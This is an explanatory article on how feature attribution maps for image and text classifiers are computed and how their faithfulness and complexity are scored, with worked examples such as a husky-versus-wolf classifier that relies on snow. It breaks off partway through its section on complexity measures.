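# How people understand feature attribution maps, and how that relates to faithfulness scores

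## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean to understand one?

A feature attribution map is an array of scores for how important each part of an input is to one output of a model. The parts are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a text, or columns in a row of a table. Software can draw the scores over a photograph as a heatmap, using colour or brightness. Such maps are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people.

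An image classifier assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, where $x$ is the photograph's pixel values, and picks the class with the highest score. An attribution map concerns one such score for one photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input feature $x_i$ to the prediction. The main difficulty is defining "contribution", for which different methods use different formulas.

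A classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background is a useful example because its builders know what a correct attribution map has to mark. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier of this kind to see whether people could find the fault. They used 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A correct map of a "wolf" decision therefore has to mark the snow. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, later built a similar classifier that relied on snow and grass.

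### How the maps are made

Colin and colleagues compared six common methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, still covers all six. The methods produce maps that look very different, even for the same photograph and the same score.

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, starts from the case of a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one photograph a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

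$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the score. In a colour image, each pixel takes the largest of its three channel values. The map looks like scattered bright points. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that these points only roughly match the regions a person would pick out, and left open whether the scatter accurately reflects how the network decides. The scatter may instead arise because the derivatives can change sharply between two photographs that look identical to a person.

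Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$G_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. The map is still made up of points, though sharper ones, and some of the sharpness comes from the photograph. An edge between white snow and dark fur can appear in the product even where the gradient has no edge. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that if the software codes black as zero, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it.

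Both formulas break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of a model with a single input, whose score rises in step with the input up to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it alone raised the score from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, for photographs usually a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

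$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input model, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. The entries of the map always sum to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. The map again looks like a field of points, and black pixels still get a value of zero because they match a black baseline.

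SmoothGrad deals with the scatter directly. It adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

$$SG_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest pictures with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The points gather into denser, more coherent patches. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose score is an average over nearby noisy photographs. They add that taking absolute values before averaging does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. Either way, the clearer picture no longer shows the original model's gradient.

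Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), leaves the pixels aside and works on the last convolutional layer of the network. There the image has become a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which responds to some kind of visual content. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, adds up the grids in proportion to their weights, and discards negative values:

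$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In VGG, a standard network of the period, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells. Interpolation stretches it to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the averaging can produce maps that do not reflect the prediction faithfully.

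Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over the image and recorded how the output changed at each position $p$:

$$O_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

They wanted to know whether a model identifies the object or just uses its surroundings, the same question as in the husky example. In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the most probable label to "tennis ball". The map consists of square patches. Colin and colleagues used squares a tenth of the image's size and moved them by the same step, which yields a grid of about 100 scores. Part of any drop in the score may occur because a photograph with a grey square in it is unusual.

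Guided backpropagation and LIME also recur in the experiments. Guided backpropagation lets only positive signals flow back through the network when it computes the gradient. Its maps seem to pick out mostly edges, according to *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025). LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs. It then displays the patches with the largest weights as separate segments.

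Someone has to choose how to colour each of these arrays before it can be displayed as a picture, and that choice can matter as much as the formula. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest. Unless the extreme values are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile, the heatmap may be almost entirely black.

Two maps can also disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $S = x_1 x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ stands for snow and $x_2$ for grey fur, so the score for "wolf" is high only if both are present. For a photograph with both, $x = (1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives snow and fur half the credit each if the baseline has neither. If the baseline already has snow, it gives fur all the credit. Both maps are correct because each measures the change in score from a different baseline.

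### Four properties of a map

Writers have often conflated several criteria for a good attribution map. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on separating two of them, faithfulness and plausibility, using terms from earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a heatmap means how well it matches what a person would have pointed to. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

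Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also worried that when a model predicts a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave a judge worse off than no explanation. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still says that researchers assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

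A third property, legibility, is how easily a viewer can see which regions a map marks, whether or not those are the right regions. Jacovi and Goldberg mention something close to it, readability, as a separate aspect of quality, but do not pursue it. Legibility deserves its own name because a viewer may be unable to tell what a map marks, and so have no chance to judge whether to believe it.

The husky classifier relies on the snow, which is one large region. But its gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so a gradient map shows a large important area as a collection of small ones, as Colin and colleagues suggest. The viewer sees specks across the background, and perhaps some on the animal, and cannot tell whether the classifier is using the snow or some intricate combination of spots. If the specks record how the classifier's score responds to each pixel, the map is faithful even though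 it is nearly illegible.

Now suppose that another method puts a single smooth blob over the animal's face. The map is legible, because anyone can see what it marks, and plausible, because most people would expect a classifier to use the face to tell a wolf from a husky. But the map is false, because the face has no bearing on this classifier's answer, and a viewer can't detect the error from the map alone. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments that show a similar problem in a real method, where guided backpropagation produced much the same crisp picture after the experimenters had replaced the network's weights with random values.

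The fourth property is usefulness, which is how much a map improves a person's performance on a task that requires understanding the model. In Colin and colleagues' behavioural view, a person understands the rules a model uses if they can apply them to predict its output on new inputs. For example, someone who understands the husky classifier will expect it to answer "wolf" for a husky in snow, while someone who was merely persuaded by the blob on the face will wrongly expect "husky". Predictions are judged against the model's answer, even when the model gets the species wrong.

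A useful attribution map is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would find the heatmaps that mark content words more convincing, so they would trust correct outputs more often and do better at their task, even though the marks have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. This objection holds for tasks where the user sees the heatmap while judging the output. It doesn't hold when people have to predict the model's answer on new examples without a map, as in the test that Colin and colleagues devised, because random words give them no rule to apply.

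### Completeness against understandability

Colin and colleagues explain why faithfulness cannot be the only aim. A list of every weight in the husky classifier would be entirely faithful, and would in principle be enough to work out its answer for any photograph, but no reader could tell from the list that the classifier relies on snow. A simple picture is easy to grasp but only approximates the model's rule, and the approximation may mislead. Colin and colleagues expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere between the two.

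Ribeiro and colleagues had already written this trade-off into LIME. From a family $G$ of simple models, their method picks the model $g$ for which the sum of two penalties is smallest:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \big[\, D(g) + C(g) \,\big]$$

Here $D(g)$ measures how much the simple model's output differs from the real model's on inputs close to the photograph, with closer inputs counting for more, and $C(g)$ measures the simple model's complexity, for example by counting its non-zero weights. A more detailed explanation lowers $D(g)$ but raises $C(g)$. In practice they fixed a limit on the number of patches or words, such as ten patches in one image example, and left the comparison of other limits to future work. The limit is meant to represent how much a reader can take in, but they did not measure this when choosing it.

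The severity of the trade-off must depend on the model. The husky classifier uses a crude rule, so a blob over the snow is easy to read and describes the rule almost completely. If a classifier identified leaves by the pattern of their veins, a blob over the leaf would be just as easy to read but would leave out almost everything important. Simplicity therefore doesn't make a map better in itself, and a measure of simplicity could at best predict usefulness for some models and some tasks.

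Finding out which maps people can use requires user studies, which are slow and expensive, whereas a formula can score thousands of maps overnight. Kares and colleagues report that some researchers hope such formulas could replace at least part of the user studies. Two obvious candidates are scores that estimate how faithful a map is to the model and scores that measure how complex the map is. Can any score computed without people show where a map falls between a complete but unreadable list of weights and a clear but wrong picture?

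## How is faithfulness scored, and do the scores agree?

Researchers estimate faithfulness by experiment. Most scores assume that if an attribution map marks what the model used, changing the marked parts of the input should affect the output more than changing other parts. The scores differ in how researchers change the input, how they turn the results into a number, and whether a higher or lower number indicates a more faithful map.

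### Deletion and Insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced Deletion and Insertion, two scores that researchers still commonly use for heatmaps. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not involve people. One existing test checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside a box someone had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a correct map fails this test whenever the model relies on something outside the box, such as the road under a car.

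To compute Deletion, the software ranks the pixels by their values in the map, sets the top batch to black, and records the model's probability for the original class. It then blacks out the next batch, and continues until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If $h_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the area is

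$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{h_{k-1} + h_k}{2}$$

A low score is good, because the probability should collapse early if the map puts the model's real evidence first.

Suppose the husky classifier gives a photograph of a wolf in snow a score of 0.9, and the software removes the pixels a quarter at a time. Map A ranks the snow highest, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Map B ranks the animal's face highest, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The area under the curve is 0.31 for map A and 0.54 for map B, so map A counts as more faithful. The Deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so squaring every value in a map of positive numbers would change how the heatmap looks but not its score.

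For insertion, the software starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels, beginning with those the map ranks highest. The score is again the area under the probability curve, but here a high score is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for Insertion because restoring an oval region onto a plain canvas might make a classifier label it "balloon". Blur reduces this risk because it has no sharp edges. They use black for Deletion because a good classifier can often recognize a small blurred region from its surroundings.

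"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares its own method, RISE, with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and gives the highest values to pixels that tend to be visible when the network assigns the class a high probability. On both networks tested, Deletion and Insertion ranked the four methods in the same order, with RISE first and occlusion last.

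### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion ignores the actual numbers in a map. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a score that uses them, known as faithfulness correlation or μFidelity. The software picks a random set $T$ of $m$ features, adds up their attributions $a_i$, and sets those features to a baseline value such as black or the average of the training data. It records how far the class score drops, repeats this for many random sets of the same size, and computes the correlation between the sums and the drops:

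$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{|T| = m} \Big( \sum_{i \in T} a_i, \;\; S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } T \text{ at baseline}) \Big)$$

Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on the map's overall scale. For example, multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged.

An image cut into 100 patches has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, so Bhatt and colleagues use a random sample and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

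### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability $p$ of the predicted class falls when the software removes the words with the highest attributions. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the software keeps only those words. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the formulas, which average over five cut-offs, $q = 1, 5, 10, 20$ and $50$ per cent of the words:

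$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_q \big[ p(x) - p(x \text{ without the top } q\%) \big]$$

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_q \big[ p(x) - p(\text{only the top } q\%) \big]$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both indicate a faithful map. For example, a model might give a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If this falls to 0.40 without the marked words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it falls to 0.90 with only the marked words, sufficiency is 0.05.

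The same map can also do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "superb", and the classifier needs only one of them. A map that marks just "brilliant" does well on sufficiency, because that word keeps the probability high, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing. For the model from the previous section that multiplies snow by grey fur, a map that marks only the snow does perfectly on comprehensiveness, because removing the snow drops the model's output from 1 to 0. It does as badly as possible on sufficiency, because the output is also 0 when there is snow but no fur.

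### What should replace the removed pixels?

When software deletes pixels from a photograph, it has to put something in their place. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, using fillers that included black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler, both for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and for a vision transformer, a newer design.

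The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the score is $S = 5x_1 + x_2$ and an image has a dark first pixel, $x_1 = 0.1$, and a bright second one, $x_2 = 0.9$. Turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 0.5, and turning the second black lowers it by 0.9. Gradient times input gives the pixels these same values, so it ranks them correctly. But if "removing" a pixel means darkening it by 0.1, the first pixel lowers the score by 0.5 and the second by only 0.1. Gradient times input then ranks the pixels in the wrong order, while gradient saliency, with values of 5 and 1, ranks them correctly.

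Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible Deletion score when the filler is black. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE compare the photograph with blacked-out versions of it, so they use the same filler as the test. According to the proof, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad are the best methods when the test adds noise instead. This part of the proof has a sign error, because noise between 0 and 1 brightens a pixel and so raises the score wherever the weight is positive, but the result does hold for noise that darkens pixels.

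Insertion rankings looked more stable, changing much less across 11 fillers. Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal response to it with the closest response to any training image. About 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an image the network can't recognise, so the maps that restore something recognisable soonest do best, whatever the filler. Low Insertion scores can also be hard to interpret. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), gradient times input and occlusion each scored lower than a random map in three out of four comparisons.

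Filling the gap with a more natural background, for instance one painted by a generative model, can leave the evidence in place, as Picard and colleagues show with the husky classifier. If the map correctly marks the snow, the generative model replaces it with new snow, so the evidence remains. If the map marks the animal, the generative model paints snow there too, which adds evidence. None of the existing fillers they tested removed information well while keeping the image close to the training data. They propose computing a separate filler for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gave a better compromise, but it also means that different networks are no longer tested with the same filler.

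### Retraining, or filling in more carefully

The other standing objection, raised earlier about occlusion, is that a classifier may fail on a damaged photograph because its training data had no images like it, rather than because it relied on the missing pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Most of the information was still there, but a network trained on whole photographs couldn't use it and got only 0.5 per cent right. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on the damaged photographs, got 63.5 per cent right, compared with 76.7 per cent for whole photographs.

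Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the result. Low accuracy is a good score because it means the map found the pixels that carry the information. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three image datasets. SmoothGrad did no better, but a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

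ROAR takes a lot of computation. The experiments required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

Retraining also has a problem in principle, because the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a map correctly marks the snow in every photograph of the husky dataset. With the snow removed, a new network could learn to tell the animals apart by their faces and still be accurate, so the correct map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise this limit. They argue that a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but if accuracy does not drop, it may only mean that other pixels held the same information.

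ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the original network instead of retraining it. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. *Smaller is Better* (2025) and *H-Sets* (2026) both chose ROAD because it needs less compute than ROAR and produces less unnatural images than Deletion. *Smaller is Better* tracks accuracy, which should fall sharply, while *H-Sets* reports the average drop in the class score, where higher is better. Filling in pixels from their neighbours may restore the evidence that was removed. For example, a patch of snow surrounded by more snow will come out white again, much as it does when a generative model fills it in.

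Both replies also leave the scores biased towards blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) first compared two ways of removing pixels without using information about any model. On photographs of birds with half the pixels removed, retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent if they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A solid hole destroys more information than scattered ones because neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other.

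They then blurred real attribution maps before computing the scores. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Some improvements were small, and ROAR gave no clear result for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had earlier found the same effect in one method, whose ROAR result rose to match those of the leading methods after smoothing.

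This bias matters for whether complexity or faithfulness better predicts what people understand. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each mask, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a blurry mask. Across attribution methods, without any added blur, total variation accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This may be partly because more faithful methods produce smoother maps, but the blurring experiment shows that smoothness also improves the score by itself. A ROAR score therefore partly measures how irregular the map is.

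### Scrambling the model instead of the image

The parameter randomisation test (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) needs no filler because it alters the network instead of the photograph. The experimenter replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and computes the map again. A map that depends on the learned weights should change, so low similarity between the old and new maps is good. Guided backpropagation maps barely change, because they mostly show edges in the photograph, which are still there after the weights are randomised.

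The test is still used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs a version of it on 100 images and measures how similar the two maps are by correlating their pixel rankings. But the test can only rule methods out. A method that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because changing the weights would change the dots.

Later work has questioned the test. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when the experimenter scrambles only the upper layers, strong signals from the intact lower layers still influence the output, so even a good map should look partly the same. Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging over noisy copies of the input. They also proposed a version that replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, which treats a map's complexity as evidence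 about its faithfulness.

### How far the scores agree

Deletion and Insertion agreed in the original experiments, but all four methods there produce blobs or patches. The agreement broke down in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which also included methods that produce fields of points. Two of them, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, pass the class score back through the network layer by layer. XRAI, by contrast, scores whole regions. The results for ImageNet were:

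| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

XRAI ranks second on Insertion and last on Deletion, while ε-LRP and DeepLIFT lead on Deletion and rank near the bottom on Insertion. A possible explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that spread-out maps do better on Insertion, where they soon add helpful detail from several places to an uninformative starting image, while sharper maps do better on Deletion, which starts with the full photograph.

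Some researchers combine the Insertion and Deletion scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts Deletion from Insertion, so higher is better. An earlier study had suggested that this difference would make rankings more stable, but the rankings still changed when Picard and colleagues tried it with a wider range of fillers.

Chan and colleagues found similar conflicts between scores for text. For one film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's map ranked last of four on sufficiency. The same map ranked first, and the map that was best on sufficiency ranked last, when scored by the share of words the software must remove before the predicted class changes.

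To find out which scores to trust, they paired maps from real methods with maps of random numbers and counted how often each score rated the real map higher. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. Comprehensiveness did best, at about 76 per cent on average, and sufficiency reached about 74 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. A score that checks whether removing the single most important word changes the answer reached only about 9 per cent, mainly because removing one word rarely does, so most pairs tie.

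This check assumes that a real method is almost always more faithful than random numbers. Hooker and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because several standard methods did worse than random on images. A score that rates the random map higher may therefore occasionally be right.

Sarpong and Commey's survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, across six attribution methods and four tasks. This figure measures disagreement between the maps, not between faithfulness scores. Because the maps differ, it matters which score is used to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

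Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the scores conflict because they measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity imperfectly. They rewrote eight scores in a common form, which specifies the altered inputs to test, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They proved that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change, so lower is better.

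In their view, each score tests a different claim that a reader might take from a map. "These words matter" could mean that the output depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. It could also mean that the numbers predict how the output will change when the words change, which is closer to what infidelity and faithfulness correlation test. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur. Examples from Chan and colleagues and the 2021 survey show that they happen in practice.

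Which statement matters depends on the use. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with loan refusals, for which American lenders must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. The method divides responsibility correctly, but the resulting notice is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix.

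These experiments mostly used ResNets, an early vision transformer, BERT (a language model from 2018) and other small text networks, so they do not show how often the scores conflict on the large models of 2026. Because the scores can disagree, if one fails to predict which maps help people, another score, or even the same score with a different filler, could give a different result.

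## How can the complexity of a map be measured?

A program can usually calculate a complexity score from the attribution map alone, so nobody has to choose a filler or run the network on a damaged photograph. But the score doesn't measure whether the map is right. A blob over the animal's face and a blob of the same shape over the snow get the same score, although only one marks what the husky classifier uses.

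Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed faithfulness correlation, also argued for keeping complexity low. In their view, an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too difficult for a user to understand, especially if there are many features. Researchers have turned this conjecture about people into several formulas, which can give conflicting results for the same map.

### Entropy and the Gini index

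Bhatt and colleagues first convert the map into shares. The share of feature $i$ is the size of its attribution, ignoring the sign, divided by the total for all $n$ features:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |a_j|}$$

The complexity of the map is the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the result would be if a pixel were drawn at random, with each pixel's chance equal to its share of the total attribution. Lower entropy means a simpler map. Entropy is 0 when one pixel has all the attribution, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ when all $n$ pixels have equal shares. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the maximum is 10.82.

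If four pixels in a 4 by 4 grid have equal attributions and the other twelve have none, each of the four has a share of one quarter, so the entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The entropy is the same whether the four pixels form a 2 by 2 block in the middle of the grid or sit in its four corners, because the formula uses each pixel's share but not its position.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, can also measure how unequally a map distributes its attributions. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to the absolute values of a map. Xplique's *Sparseness*, a documentation page for a software library, gives the formula, where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest absolute value:

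$$G = \frac{2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \, x_{(i)}}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The Gini index runs from 0, when all pixels have the same value, to almost 1, when a single pixel has all the attribution. Unlike with entropy, a higher value means a more concentrated map. Quantus, another software library, calls the score "sparseness" and also treats higher values as better.

On the 4 by 4 grid, the marked pixels take places 13 to 16 in the sorted list. If each has the value 1, the first term is $2 \times 58 / (16 \times 4) = 1.81$. Subtracting $17/16$ leaves 0.75. The block and the corners again give the same result, because sorting the values discards their positions.

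If a map of $n$ pixels marks $m$ of them equally and leaves the rest at zero, its entropy is $\ln m$ and its Gini index is $1 - m/n$. Entropy therefore depends on the number of marked pixels, and the Gini index on their share of the image. With four marked pixels, the entropy is 1.39 on a grid of any size, while the Gini index is 0.94 on an 8 by 8 grid.

The two scores can also rank maps in opposite orders. Suppose one pixel on the 4 by 4 grid has 75 per cent of the attribution and the other 15 share the rest equally. This map's entropy is 1.24, which makes it simpler than the map with four equal pixels, but its Gini index is 0.69, which makes it less concentrated. Entropy gives more weight to the single peak, while the Gini index gives more weight to the faint attribution around it. A viewer's impression may depend on whether the chosen colours make that faint attribution visible.

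Both scores change if someone rescales the map. Four pixels with attributions of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.21. Squaring the values lowers the entropy to 0.82 but leaves the Deletion score unchanged. A developer can therefore make a map score as simpler without learning anything new about the model, though the squared map may well look cleaner.

Low complexity can come from the model as well as from the attribution method. Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to compare ways of training a network. They hypothesized that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, leads to much more concentrated maps than ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, with similar accuracy. A comparison of complexity scores from different networks therefore reflects both the method and the network.

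Entropy ignores the positions of features, but this matters less for text, because a reader can take in a marked word even if its neighbours aren't marked. Entropy is still used for text in 2026. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a chapter first released as a preprint in 2024, applies it to maps over words. *DocXEval* (October 2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that interpret documents, computes entropy over groups of features rather than single features. A map over ten words or ten groups has an entropy of at most 2.30, so a reader has far less to sort through than in a map over a photograph.

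### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, asked how many of the top-ranked features are needed to pin down the model's prediction. Their procedure ranks the features by the size of their attributions, keeps the top $k$ at their original values and lets all the others vary. It then measures how far the prediction strays on average. Effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which this error stays below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

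$$k^* = \min \big\{ k : \mathbb{E}\big[ \ell\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x}_k)\big) \big] < \epsilon \big\}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_k$ is a copy of the input that keeps only the top $k$ features, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two predictions. A lower number means a simpler explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that such an explanation is also broad, because it covers every input that shares the top $k$ features.

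Unlike entropy and the Gini index, effective complexity is computed using the model, so it also depends on how faithful the map is. If a map of the husky classifier ranks the snow first, keeping a modest number of pixels may be enough for the classifier to still answer "wolf". If a map ranks the animal first, the whole animal and then some snow must be kept before the answer settles. The second map therefore gets a worse score, even if its highlighted region is smaller and neater. If effective complexity predicted how well people understand a model, it would be unclear whether simplicity or faithfulness was responsible.

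On photographs, the score can also fail to distinguish between maps. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, used Quantus to compute it for two maps of 50,176 pixels each and got 50,172 and 50,176, so almost every pixel counted as important in both. Scores this close to the total suggest that the software was in effect counting pixels with a non-negligible value. *DocXEval* reports the score as a fraction of all features, which makes inputs of different sizes comparable.

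Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intended their scores to reduce the cost of user studies, not replace them, by narrowing down the explanations that researchers show to participants.

### Compressed file size

Colin and colleagues wanted a measure of the whole picture. Ideally, they write, they would have used the Kolmogorov complexity of each map, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. A plain white square needs a short program, while a field of random dots needs one that lists every dot. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so they used a standard compression format, JPEG, as a substitute:

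$$K(M) \approx \text{size of the JPEG file of map } M$$

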